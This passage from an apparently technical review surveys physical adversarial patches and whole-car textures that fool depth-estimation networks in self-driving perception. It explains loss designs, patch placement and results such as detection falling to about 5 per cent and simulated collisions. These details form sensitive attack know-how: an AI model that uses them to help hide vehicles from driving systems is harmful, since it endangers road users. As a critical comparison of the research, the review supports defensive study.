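Cheng and colleagues also tried letting every mask pixel vary freely, which produced scattered specks that would be hard to print and attach. They tried starting from grids of up to 9 × 9 small rectangles, which did about as well as a single patch once the total area had shrunk to a ninth of the rear.

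**Making it look like dirt.** The style penalty comes from style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the manner of another. With the patch region and the car's position held fixed, Cheng and colleagues measured how much its weight λ costs the attack on Monodepth2:

| Style weight λ | Mean depth error | Affected-area ratio | Similarity to the style picture (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.09 m | 0.373 | 0.108 |
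| 1 | 7.69 m | 0.246 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 1.44 m | 0.003 | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0.65 m | 0.001 | 0.993 |

A patch that closely matches the style picture hardly works. The paper's default of λ = 1 is a compromise, and the patch still looks clearly different from the picture by this measure. The paper cites earlier human studies of style transfer to support its claim that people find such patches natural.

### Why region search needs the object-oriented loss

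Mean depth error and affected-area ratio together show whether an error has spread beyond the patch. For example, if an 11-pixel patch on a 100-pixel object causes 40 m of error on its own pixels and none elsewhere, the mean error is 11 × 40 / 100 = 4.4 m and the ratio is 0.11. If instead 65 of the object's pixels are wrong by 25 m each, the mean error is 16.25 m and the ratio is 0.65. The largest error is smaller in the second case, but most of the object appears at the wrong depth.

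Cheng and colleagues tested their two main ideas separately on Monodepth2. The car stood 7 m from the camera in 100 KITTI scenes, and the patch covered a ninth of its rear. They counted a pixel as affected if its estimated depth changed by at least 10 m.

| Loss | Patch region | Mean depth error | Affected-area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-oriented | Fixed | 8.47 m | 0.23 |
| Patch-oriented | Found by search | 6.38 m | 0.16 |
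| Object-oriented | Fixed | 14.95 m | 0.52 |
| Object-oriented | Found by search | 16.84 m | 0.65 |

The object-oriented loss accounts for most of the gain. With the patch-oriented loss, the patch covers about 11 per cent of the car and the affected area is 23 per cent, so at least half of the affected pixels still lie outside the patch.

Region search helps with the object-oriented loss but hurts with the patch-oriented one. With the object-oriented loss, the gradient indicates which border movement does the most damage to the estimated depth of the whole car. With the patch-oriented loss, the borders determine both where the pattern goes and which pixels count, so the search can lower the loss by selecting pixels that are easy to make look farther away, even if the estimated depth of the rest of the car barely changes. Cheng and colleagues similarly explain that a patch-oriented loss contains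 no information about the object as a whole.

The ablation understates how much the region can matter, because its fixed region was the best of nine. With patches of equal area, the error on Monodepth2 ranged from 3.23 to 14.95 m across the nine regions. Compared with the best fixed region, the search raised the error from 7.70 to 15.23 m on DepthHints, but only from 5.66 to 6.31 m on ManyDepth. An older search method, which moves a patch of fixed size a few pixels at a time, did worse than the best fixed region on all three networks.

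The attack also works on other objects, with varying success. The best patches caused 10 to 14 m of error on a pedestrian, but only 8.26 m, 4.54 m and 3.57 m on a traffic barrier, depending on the network. Cheng and colleagues also optimised a patch for each of three vehicles and tested every patch on all three. The patches caused 10.23 to 12.84 m of error on the vehicles they were optimised for and 5.37 to 9.66 m on the others, so an attacker would not need a photograph of the exact car.

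### From wrong depth to a missed car

A depth error matters in practice if it changes which objects the vehicle detects, and where. Cheng and colleagues tested this with PointPillars, a detector designed for LiDAR point clouds. They retrained it on pseudo-LiDAR that Monodepth2 produced from KITTI images, because pseudo-LiDAR differs from real LiDAR in density and distribution. The retrained detector found the unpatched car in all 100 scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the car once it carried the patch.

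| Patch area, as a share of the car's rear | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 2/9 | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A larger depth error did not mean more missed cars. With the smallest patch, ManyDepth had by far the lowest mean depth error of the three networks, but the detector missed the car most often when using ManyDepth's depth maps. A likely reason is that even a moderate error can break up the car's shape in the point cloud if the error varies across the car's surface. The detector had also been trained only on Monodepth2's point clouds, which may have made it more fragile on those from the other two networks.

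In the field test, a second car followed 7 to 10 m behind a car with a printed patch and filmed it with a phone. Cheng and colleagues drove three routes with different light, turns and backgrounds, once without the patch and once with it. They ran Monodepth2 and the detector on five frames from each second of video.

| Route | Depth error without patch | Depth error with patch | Detection rate without patch | Detection rate with patch |
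|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 98.32% | 9.62% |
| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 85.92% | 2.70% |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 86.57% | 2.49% |
| All | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 90.70% | 5.16% |

The totals cover 1,291 frames without the patch and 1,278 with it. The errors here are relative to the car's distance, calculated from its known height and its height in the image, so they estimate the true error. The digital tests only compare two predictions.

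This is strong evidence that a small patch can keep working through minutes of real driving, because a detection rate of 5 per cent leaves the system few frames in which to recover. But the conditions favoured the attacker, since Cheng and colleagues had full access to the depth network, had optimised the patch on a photograph of the same car, and used a short following distance. The experiment also did not go beyond the detector, so it does not show what a complete driving system would have done. Cheng and colleagues note that the car remains visible in the colour image, so a detector that combined the image with pseudo-LiDAR might still find it, but could get its distance wrong. In their digital tests, the error shrank with distance but remained above 3 m. Only one filter, a median blur, weakened the attack much, and it also made normal depth estimates worse.

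### Rewarding error outside the patch

*APARATE* keeps the whole-object goal and changes how the loss weighs different parts of the object. It splits the error into a part on the patch and a part on the rest of the target:

L_depth = L_on² + L_off

Each part measures how far the predicted depth is from the attacker's target depth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring L_on reduces the effect of small errors on the patch. If both parts equal 0.2, a small improvement outside the patch lowers the loss 2.5 times as much as the same improvement on it, because the slope of L_off is 1 and the slope of L_on² is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The optimisation therefore favours spreading the effect beyond the patch over perfecting the depth on it. When L_on is above 0.5, the slope of L_on² exceeds 1, so improving the depth on the patch lowers the loss more.

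*APARATE* also automates patch placement. During optimisation, an object detector finds the cars or pedestrians in ordinary KITTI images, and the software puts the patch at the centre of each detected box. This optimises one pattern to work on many objects at many distances. The attack itself does not use the detector.

With a patch scale of 0.2, the results on 100 KITTI scenes were:

| Network | Error, close objects | Affected-area ratio, close objects | Error, far objects | Affected-area ratio, far objects |
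|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| DepthHints | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| ManyDepth | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

These errors are differences in normalised disparity, where 1 is the nearest point in the image and 0 the farthest. Disparity is proportional to inverse depth, so the same error can correspond to very different changes in distance. If the farthest point is effectively at infinity, a car whose disparity falls by 0.55, from 0.8 to 0.25, appears 3.2 times as far away, at 64 m instead of 20 m. If the disparity falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the car appears 12 times as far away. *APARATE* wrongly treats an error of 0.55 as a 55 per cent increase in distance, so that a car at 20 m appears at 31 m. Its abstract gives a mean error of more than 14 m, but the results tables contain only normalised values.

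The division into close and far objects has the same problem. *APARATE* sets the boundary at a disparity of 0.5 and treats this as 50 m on a scale of 100 m. In inverse depth, 0.5 corresponds to about twice the distance to the nearest visible point. If the nearest visible stretch of road is 6 m away, "far" begins at about 12 m. The far objects, which have lower scores, may therefore include cars at ordinary following distances.

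The ratio of 0.99 is relative to the detector's rectangular box, which includes some background around the object. If the car only blended into its background, the background pixels in the box would hardly change. A ratio close to 1 therefore suggests that the patch affects the whole box, including the background.

*SSAP* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split loss and also tests the attack on a newer kind of network, MIMDepth. MIMDepth is built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, and its developers had reported that it resisted noise and attacks well. The patch caused an error of 0.59 on MIMDepth, slightly more than on the three older networks, with a ratio of 0.99.

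For those three networks, the scores Guesmi and colleagues report in *SSAP* match *APARATE*'s scores for close objects to the second decimal at every patch size. Yet *SSAP* describes a single average over objects at all distances and a much shorter optimisation. The two sets of scores are better treated as one measurement than as a result and its replication.

### Patches disguised as posters

Guesmi and colleagues had earlier built a patch for indoor scenes, where a robot might pass a picture on a wall. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *SAAM*, start from a natural image N and add a bounded change δ:

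P = N + δ, with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Unlike the style penalty of Cheng and colleagues, this is a hard limit. It works like the norm bound in a digital attack but applies only to the patch. How visible the change is depends on ε, which the paper gives as 0.3 in the text but 0.03 in the list of settings. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, these limits are about 77 and 8. The finished patch had a similarity score (SSIM) of 0.91 with the original picture when it covered 1 per cent of the image.

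At that size, and with no particular target depth, the errors on indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset were:

| Network | Error | Affected-area ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseDepth | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Monodepth2 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| GLPDepth | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| MIMDepth | 0.42 | 0.97 |

A patch of random noise caused an error of only 0.01 and affected no pixels, so the effect came from the optimised pattern and not merely from the presence of an unfamiliar object.

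Both the loss and the scores in *SAAM* count only the pixels under the patch, so a ratio of 0.99 means that the network misjudged nearly the whole patch, not that the error spread beyond it. *SAAM* shares this patch-oriented goal with the 2020 work, but its patch is better disguised. The patch can still hide an object if it covers enough of the object and its predicted depth matches the surroundings. The paper shows examples of this but reports no success rate.

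The two papers' results also differ for MIMDepth, which was the most resistant of the four networks in *SAAM* and the least resistant of the four in *SSAP*. The scenes, the losses and the pixels counted all differ, so neither result establishes whether transformers resist patches better than older architectures.

### Other shapes

Nearly all of these patches are rectangles. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether other shapes work better. They add a slope for each side of the soft rectangular mask, so that it can form any quadrilateral. They also define a circular mask whose centre and radius the optimisation can adjust.

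The loss also favours depth errors outside the patch. It uses x² on the patch and eˣ on the rest of the car, where x is the remaining gap to the attack's target. The slope of eˣ is always greater than that of x². At x = 0.1 the slopes are 1.11 and 0.2, and as x approaches zero they approach 1 and 0. The optimisation therefore keeps reducing the gap on the rest of the car after the patch area has nearly reached its target.

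The comparison of patch shapes used Monodepth2 and a patch covering about 11 per cent of the car. The "farther" attack pushes the car's inverse depth to zero, while the "vanish" attack is meant to reproduce the depth map of the same scene without the car.

| Shape | Mean depth error, "farther" | Mean depth error, "vanish" |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrilateral | 19.18 m | 11.66 m |
| Rectangle | 19.18 m | 9.54 m |
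| Circle | 19.27 m | 11.67 m |

Shape makes almost no difference when the goal is to move the car away. The "vanish" goal is to match the background, so a larger error isn't necessarily better. The quadrilateral came closest to the target map, with a mean squared error of 11.72, against 12.93 for the circle and 14.43 for the rectangle. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an irregular shape suits the more complex target.

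In the other tests by Zhao and colleagues, the loss appears to be the main factor. A rectangle caused 16.53 m of error with no search for a better place or shape. The search raised this to 19.18 m, a modest gain similar to the one Cheng and colleagues found on the same network. The error fell to 7.34 m with only the on-patch part of the loss, but was still 17.72 m with only the off-patch part.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the ablation in *SSAP*, where the off-patch part of the loss alone gave the weakest attack, with an error of 0.18 against 0.24 for a conventional loss and 0.55 for the split one. The ablation is more puzzling because Guesmi and colleagues average both parts over the whole image before squaring them. For a patch that covers 1 per cent of the image, L_on therefore can't exceed 0.01 and its square has a slope of at most 0.02, so removing that term should barely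 matter. Both papers show that a loss which favours the rest of the object can spread the error widely, but their results differ on what the on-patch term contributes.

Zhao and colleagues also optimised a pattern for the entire car and then cut out the best-placed patch, but the error dropped to 2.93 m. A pattern made for the whole car evidently depends on parts that the cut removes, so an attacker has to optimise a patch at its final size and shape.

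In physical tests with printed patches on cars 7 m away, Zhao and colleagues report errors above 7 m, in scenes with one car and with several. They give no frame counts or detection rates, so the field test by Cheng and colleagues is more informative. Zhao and colleagues also report that strong light washes out the pattern and that rain, snow or poor visibility hide its details. The patches could make a car appear nearer or farther away, but struggled to shift it sideways, for instance two metres to the left. Making a car appear nearer changed the estimate by fewer metres than making it appear farther away. In their example, the average estimate fell from 6.77 to 5.05 m.

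### How far the scores compare

All five attacks have published results on Monodepth2, but the scores do not form a ranking:

| Attack | Error counted over | Threshold for an affected pixel | Mean depth error | Affected-area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Car | 10 m | 16.84 m | 0.65 |
| *APARATE*, close objects | Detector's box | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Guesmi and colleagues, *SAAM* | Patch | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
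| Guesmi and colleagues, *SSAP* | Detector's box | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Car | 0.01 | 19.18 m | 0.98 |

Only Cheng and colleagues require a change of 10 m before a pixel counts, so their 0.65 may describe a stronger effect than some of the higher ratios. Zhao and colleagues describe their ratio as measuring a change from normal depth, but their printed formula measures the distance from the attacker's target, so a perfect attack would score zero.

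Testing several attacks in one set-up should give a more reliable comparison, but each test depends on how faithfully it reproduces the older attacks. *APARATE* reports 0.21 and 0.47 for the patch of Cheng and colleagues, and attributes the low scores partly to training for a single distance. But their method varies the car's size and position at every training step, and only the main evaluation uses a fixed 7 m. *APARATE* also says that the patch affects only the area it covers, but this contradicts the published ratio of 0.65 for a patch on a ninth of the car. Zhao and colleagues ran the original code and measured an error of 7.19 m, which is less than half the published error but still far more than a local effect would produce.

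Zhao and colleagues report a depth error of only 1.45 m for the 2020 patch. They used the original patches, which *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* had optimised for two other networks, so the low error partly reflects poor transfer to Monodepth2. When Cheng and colleagues optimised a patch-oriented loss directly for Monodepth2, the error was 8.47 m. Their ablation is the fairer test of what the object-oriented loss adds, because the network, the car and the patch area stay the same.

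None of the five studies tested Depth Anything or its successors, so the error figures describe depth models from before 2024.

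## Textures that cover the whole object

An attacker who can repaint an entire car can change the same pixels over which the loss measures error, so the texture does not have to affect distant pixels as a small pattern would. The difficulty is that a car's surface curves and a camera may see it from any side, so attackers optimise the texture on a 3D model of the car instead of pasting a flat picture onto photographs.

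### How a gradient reaches the paint

A 3D model stores the car's surface as a mesh of small triangles. A separate flat image, the texture, holds the colours, and a UV map links each point on the mesh to a position in that image. To draw a pixel, a renderer finds the visible triangle at that pixel, looks up the colours at the matching place in the texture and multiplies them by the brightness of the light there:

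I(u) = s(u) · Σ wₖ(u) · Tₖ

Here I(u) is the colour of image pixel u, s(u) is the light, Tₖ is the colour of texture element k, and the weights wₖ(u) blend the few elements nearest to the looked-up position. If the light factor is 0.8 and four elements contribute equally, brightening one of them by 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.02. A differentiable renderer calculates these slopes along with the picture, so the depth network's gradient can continue past the image to the paint:

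∂L/∂Tₖ = Σ ∂L/∂I(u) · s(u) · wₖ(u), summed over the pixels u that show element k

A texture element on the side of the car facing away from the camera gets no gradient from that view, so the attacker has to average over many camera positions. Some parts of the car are then visible far more often than others, and the gradients from two views can push the same element in opposite directions. *R-PGA* (2026) cites earlier camouflage work that corrects for both problems.

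Colours vary smoothly in these formulas, but a pixel at the edge of a triangle jumps from one surface to another when the edge moves. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that replaces the jump with a gradual transition, much like the soft mask borders in the patch attack by Cheng and colleagues. The gradual transition matters most when an attack changes an object's shape as well as its colour.

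Early attacks on vehicle detectors had no such renderer. According to *CNCA* (2024), one used a neural network trained to imitate the rendering and detection of a painted car, and another used a genetic algorithm to search for patterns.

Simulators for driving and robotics usually render realistic scenes but don't provide gradients. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an attack on robot arms, gets around this by rendering twice. The simulator draws the whole scene, and a differentiable renderer draws only the target object with the same pose and lighting. A mask then combines the two images, as when an attacker pastes a patch into a photograph.

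Zheng and colleagues build their training images in the same way, with backgrounds from the driving simulator CARLA. For detectors that combine several cameras, the renderer also needs the target's position relative to each camera, as in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026).

### 3D²Fool and its repeated seed

Different car models have different UV maps, so a texture made for one car would arrive scrambled on another. Zheng and colleagues avoid this in their attack, 3D²Fool, which they present as the first whole-vehicle texture against MDE. They optimise only a small square pattern, the texture seed, which repeats across the car like wallpaper. Each optimisation step works like this:

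1. Flip or rotate the seed at random, repeat it to fill a sheet, and cut a piece from a random place in the sheet.
2. Wrap the piece around the 3D car and render it from one of the training viewpoints, which cover all angles at distances of 3 to 15 m.
3. Lighten or shade parts of the rendered car, add simulated rain and fog based on the scene's depth map, and vary the colours.
4. Insert the car into a street scene and run the depth network.
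5. Adjust the seed to lower the loss.

Because the cut is random, the attack can't depend on a particular detail landing on a door or a bumper. The seed is 128 × 128 pixels and the final texture is 512 × 512, so the optimisation adjusts a sixteenth as many pixels as it would for a texture without repeats.

The loss combines the vanishing, smoothness and colour terms described earlier. Zheng and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on Monodepth2. The table gives mean depth errors in metres:

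| Loss terms | Neither module | Repeated seed only | Simulated weather only | Both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 7.36 | 10.93 | 8.08 | 12.54 |
| Vanishing and colour | 7.24 | 10.10 | 7.62 | 11.36 |
| Vanishing and smoothness | 8.06 | 11.42 | 9.31 | 13.04 |
| All three | 7.67 | 11.06 | 8.15 | 12.75 |

With all three terms, the repeated seed adds 3.39 m to the error. Simulated weather adds 0.48 m by itself but 1.69 m when the repeated seed is already used. The smoothness penalty increases the error even though it restricts the pattern, probably because it discourages fine detail that a camera would lose anyway. Restricting the colours reduces the error by 0.29 m when the smoothness penalty is also used.

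The benefit of the repeated seed depends partly on the test. Zheng and colleagues applied textures to the test cars with a function that projects them by position in the simulated world and ignores the UV map. This distorts a texture optimised for one UV layout, whereas 3D²Fool's random cuts prepare its seed for such shifts. An attacker who painted one known car exactly as in the optimisation might therefore gain less from repeating the seed.

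The complete method has an error of exactly 12.75 m in both the ablation and the main comparison. This is also puzzling, because according to *Supplementary Material for “Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation”*, the ablation used a Tesla Model 3 and the main comparison used four other cars.

### Patches spread over a car

For the main comparison, Zheng and colleagues covered the four simulated cars with 3D²Fool's texture, a random texture or the patterns from four patch attacks. Each cell gives the mean depth error in metres, followed by the affected-area ratio at a threshold of 10 m:

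| Pattern on the car | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | RobustDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.25 / 1.9% | 1.12 / 1.6% | 0.82 / 0.6% | 0.13 / 0.0% |
| Random texture | 3.07 / 7.6% | 2.83 / 4.1% | 1.09 / 1.1% | 0.24 / 0.0% |
| *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* | 6.14 / 22.3% | 5.79 / 19.9% | 2.62 / 3.1% | 0.83 / 0.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5.62 / 19.4% | 4.78 / 14.4% | 2.20 / 2.3% | 0.51 / 0.2% |
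| *APARATE* | 6.88 / 26.5% | 6.05 / 21.3% | 3.13 / 9.7% | 0.95 / 0.7% |
| *SAAM* | 2.82 / 3.4% | 2.21 / 2.5% | 1.01 / 1.5% | 0.31 / 0.0% |
| 3D²Fool | 12.75 / 49.6% | 10.31 / 41.3% | 6.78 / 25.0% | 2.24 / 3.2% |

3D²Fool causes the largest error on every network, and on Monodepth2 it causes nearly twice the error of the next best pattern. On average, the estimated depth changes by 10 m or more for only about half of the car's pixels, although Zheng and colleagues describe the car as vanishing from the depth map.

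Normal paint, in the first row, should score zero under the published formula, because the formula would subtract the prediction for the normal car from itself. The score isn't zero, so the measure must use a different reference, and about a metre of each Monodepth2 score may have nothing to do with the attack. A random texture adds about two metres more, which suggests that unfamiliar paint alone disturbs this network somewhat.

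RobustDepth is much harder to fool. Its error under 3D²Fool is 2.24 m, less than a random texture causes on Monodepth2, and the predicted depth shifts by 10 m for only 3 per cent of the car's pixels. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its training on simulated bad weather. That training was not designed to counter attacks, so the result suggests that general robustness helps, at least against a texture of this kind. A detector using RobustDepth's depth maps could still miss the car, however. In the patch tests by Cheng and colleagues, ManyDepth had the lowest depth error of three networks but the most missed cars.

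None of the four rival patterns was tested in its intended form. Zheng and colleagues retrained each patch attack on their own images, then spread the resulting pattern over the whole car. They call this a fair comparison, and it does give every pattern the same area. But a patch attack optimises a flat pattern for a particular use, and Cheng and colleagues also optimise the patch's position on the car. Zheng and colleagues note that the spread patterns do worse than the patches did in the original papers, and attribute this to warping and deformation.

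The attack by Cheng and colleagues was much weaker when its pattern covered the whole car. On Monodepth2, their patch caused 16.84 m of error and affected 65 per cent of the car when it covered a ninth of the rear. Retrained and spread over the entire car, the pattern caused 5.62 m of error and affected 19 per cent. The first test used a single view from 7 m behind the car, while the second used all angles and a range of distances, so 5.62 m doesn't measure the error the patch can cause from behind. In tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, cutting a patch out of a whole-car pattern weakened the attack by a similar amount.

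When the patterns are spread over the whole object, patch-oriented and object-oriented losses no longer differ, because the patch covers the object. The 2020 patch, which uses a patch-oriented loss, scores slightly higher than the patch by Cheng and colleagues, although an object-oriented loss nearly doubled the error when Cheng and colleagues compared the two losses on equal terms. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower score of Cheng and colleagues' patch to its natural-looking style. The rival patches may be further handicapped on the other three networks, because the supplement mentions retraining them only on Monodepth2.

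The ablation offers a more useful comparison. Without its two modules, 3D²Fool optimises a texture for the whole car but not for repetition or bad weather. This texture causes an error of 7.67 m, only 0.79 m more than *APARATE*'s pattern after spreading. Most of 3D²Fool's lead therefore comes from preparing the pattern for the way the test applies it. To show that full coverage beats a well-placed patch, a study would have to photograph both from the same positions, with the patch at its intended size and place.

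The poster-like patch in *SAAM*, by Guesmi and colleagues, shows the largest gap between the original claims and the results in this table. *SAAM* reports a 60 per cent depth error and an affected-area ratio of 99 per cent. On Zheng and colleagues' cars, the ratio is 3.4 per cent, lower than for a random texture.

Both figures can be correct, because the 99 per cent covers only the pixels under the patch and uses a much lower threshold, a change of 0.1 in the normalised depth value. If that value is inverse depth, a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 makes a surface appear a quarter farther away. A surface at 8 m would then appear at 10 m, and that 2 m error meets the *SAAM* threshold but falls far short of Zheng and colleagues' 10 m threshold. *SAAM* was also designed for indoor scenes, and its patch has to stay close to a natural picture. The low score on a car therefore doesn't refute the indoor result.

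### Where the camera stands

The main argument for covering the whole car is that a patch on the rear can't be seen from the side. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, 3D²Fool caused larger errors than the spread patterns at every angle and distance. Its error on Monodepth2 exceeded 20 m at angles of 60 to 120 degrees and 230 to 300 degrees, which are presumably views of the car's sides.

The other angles must be much weaker. The two ranges make up 130 of the 360 degrees. If the cameras were spread evenly and the overall average was 12.75 m, the error at the remaining angles averaged at most

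(12.75 − 0.36 × 20) / 0.64 ≈ 8.7 m

Those angles include the view from directly behind, which matters most when one vehicle follows another and is the view for which Cheng and colleagues optimised their patch. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results to sloping surfaces and to the small area of texture visible from some angles. Even "whole-object" textures usually leave windows, lights and wheels unpainted.

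The effect also weakens with distance. Most of the patterns worked well within 9 m and less well beyond that. The pattern by Cheng and colleagues was weaker at close range but changed less with distance.

The depth error caused by 3D²Fool was 3.9 per cent lower in simulated sunshine and 3.4 per cent lower in simulated rain than under cloud. For the 2020 patch pattern, the reductions were 19.1 and 6.7 per cent. Fog increased the error for all the attacks, but Monodepth2 also performs badly in fog without an attack.

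The same seed works on other objects after rescaling. It caused 14.11 m of error on a truck, 15.07 m on a bus and 8.37 m on a pedestrian. The spread pattern of Cheng and colleagues caused only 3.22 m of error on the pedestrian, while the best patches in their own tests caused 10 to 14 m. The doubts about the comparison therefore apply here too.

The supplement also tests whether a detector misses the car, using PointPillars on pseudo-LiDAR as Cheng and colleagues did. The observing car drives to the side of the target, where the texture works best. PointPillars detected the normal car in 78 to 86 per cent of frames, depending on the weather, and the textured car in 3 to 6 per cent. Cheng and colleagues reduced detection to about 5 per cent on real roads with a patch on part of the rear. Covering the whole car can therefore lower the detection rate only slightly further for a camera behind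 it, but has the advantage of also working from the side.

### A model car in place of a real one

Zheng and colleagues printed the texture, pasted it onto a 1:24 scale Tesla Model Y and took 300 photographs, varying the place, angle and distance. Monodepth2's mean error was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors, compared with 1.05 m and 1.22 m for the car without the texture. The affected-area ratios with the texture were 0.40 outdoors and 0.42 indoors.

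At 30 cm from the camera, a 1:24 model looks as large as a real car at 7.2 m. An error of 10 m therefore describes how far Monodepth2, which was trained on street scenes, misplaces what appears to be a full-size car, not a distance on the table. But the surroundings, which depth networks also use as cues, aren't to scale. The test shows that the texture still works after being printed and wrapped around a curved body, but it provides less evidence about moving traffic, full-size panels or reflections from real car paint.

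In its overview of earlier attacks, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) lists the errors above 6 m from Cheng and colleagues' patch alongside the errors beyond 10 m from Zheng and colleagues' texture, and treats the texture as an extension of the patch. The patch has stronger physical evidence despite its smaller errors, because its figure comes from a real car in traffic and the texture's comes from a toy.

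### One texture against two networks

An object detector that works on the colour image may still find a car that has vanished from the depth map. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) attacks both the detector and the depth estimator with one pattern. It represents the car by 3D Gaussian splatting, which replaces the mesh with a cloud of soft blobs, each with a position, size, rotation, colour and opacity. A program can build the cloud from a few photographs, which avoids the work of building the mesh and simulated world that most earlier camouflage needed. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* also criticises these simulated worlds for differing from the real one.

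The attack adds two losses, averaged over views:

L_detect = −log(1 − p)

L_depth = average of (log d′ᵢ − log dᵢ − s · β)² over the car's region

Here p is the detector's highest confidence that it sees a vehicle. The sign s is +1 to make the car appear farther away and −1 to make it appear closer, and β sets how far it shifts. The largest β tested was 0.10, which multiplies distance by e^0.10, or about 1.105. A car at 20 m should then appear at 22.1 m, or at 18.1 m with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues found that the average shift closely followed the chosen value in both directions. This attack produces a small, controlled error, while 3D²Fool is optimized to make the error as large as possible.

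Their comparison with earlier attacks gives the detector's mean average precision and AbsRel, the average depth error as a share of the true depth:

| Attack | Detection mAP | AbsRel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.68% | 0.1878 |
| *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* | 58.36% | 0.1912 |
| *SAAM* | 52.14% | 0.1926 |
| 3D²Fool | 67.06% | 0.1952 |
| *BiTAA* | 15.03% | 0.1989 |

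The detection result is strong, although one paragraph of the paper gives 6.05 per cent where the table and introduction give 15.03. The depth result is weak, with *BiTAA* adding 0.0111 to the absolute relative error (AbsRel), or about 22 cm for a car at 20 m. For 3D²Fool the increase is 0.0074, or about 15 cm, whereas Zheng and colleagues report 10 m or more. AbsRel measures error against the true depth, so it can fall when an attack pushes a wrong estimate towards the truth, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either the reproduced 3D²Fool texture was far less effective than the original or the two set-ups measure very different things.

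3D²Fool reduced detection only from 74.68 to 67.06 per cent, so a texture made to attack depth estimation leaves the car mostly visible to these image detectors. Zhang and colleagues also optimised patterns against each task alone and tested them on the other. Patterns made against detectors raised the relative depth error by 17.1 per cent on average, while patterns made against depth networks lowered detection by 5.6 per cent. The 17.1 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the main table, where attacks on detectors raised the depth error by less than 1 per cent and even the joint attack raised it by only 5.9 per cent.

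These transfer tests include a newer model, the first Depth Anything. Its relative error rose by an average of 18.0 per cent under patterns made to attack detectors, compared with 11.6 per cent for Monodepth2. Its larger training set evidently gave it no special protection in these tests.

Zhang and colleagues pasted printed patterns onto a 1:30 model car and photographed it from four viewpoints. The detector classified it as an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink, and the depth maps changed over the bodywork, but the paper does not quantify the depth error for this test. In simulation, the optimisation can change the blobs' positions, sizes and opacity as well as their colours, but paper on a fixed car body can reproduce only the colours. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses flat discs instead of blobs because a disc's orientation defines the surface, which helps when a LiDAR also scans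 the object.

When an attack targets several networks at once, their gradients can point in opposite directions and cancel. Liu, Wang and colleagues choose networks whose gradients are neither too similar nor too different, then redirect the conflicting parts before each update. They report whole-vehicle textures that cause errors in a detector and a depth network at the same time.

### Matching the background

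Pushing every pixel of a car to infinity leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, argue that such attacks therefore hide nothing, since the outline remains. Their whole-car texture aims at networks that estimate depth from two cameras, and it tries to give the car the depth of its surroundings. The lower part of a car is close in depth to the road beside it and the upper part is not, so the loss treats them separately:

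L_merge = (d_upper − b_upper)² + (d_lower − b_lower)²

Each d is the average predicted depth of that part of the car, and each b is the average depth of the background next to it. The texture must work in both images, so the renderer draws the car from each camera's exact position.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues measure the share of the car's pixels whose depth differs clearly from the background in the same row. In simulation with the network PSMNet, that share was 63 per cent for a normal car and 6 per cent with the texture. They also replaced their merging loss with the vanishing loss of Zheng and colleagues and kept everything else the same. The texture then changed the depth of 52 per cent of the car's pixels, compared with 57 per cent for the merging loss, but 41 per cent still stood out from the background. An affected-area ratio would hardly distinguish these two results, although the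 car is conspicuous in the depth map with the vanishing loss and almost absent with the merging loss.

The effect varied little with viewpoint. Between 5 and 7 per cent of pixels stood out across twelve headings around the car, and 8 per cent did at 15 to 20 m. Zhao, Huai and colleagues then fed the results into Apollo, an open-source driving system, and counted collisions. The car driven by Apollo hit the textured car in 62 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the depth network, and never hit a car with normal paint. Unlike the detection tests, this test includes the planning software. Two earlier stereo patches led to collisions in 4 to 17 per cent of runs, but they too were flat patterns applied to a 3D car.

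The physical test again used a scale model, this time a 3D-printed sedan at 1:30 scale. In 300 pairs of photographs, 7 to 10 per cent of the textured car's pixels stood out, compared with 40 to 56 per cent of the plain car's.

### What full coverage costs

Covering a whole car requires the attacker to print and fit far more material than a patch does, even with windows and wheels left out. A patch can cover a ninth of a car's rear, which is 0.3 m² if the car is a box 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. The sides, ends and top of that box total 27 m², ninety times as much. Leaving out large parts of the body is risky, since *CNCA* attributes an earlier texture's limited success against detectors to partial coverage.

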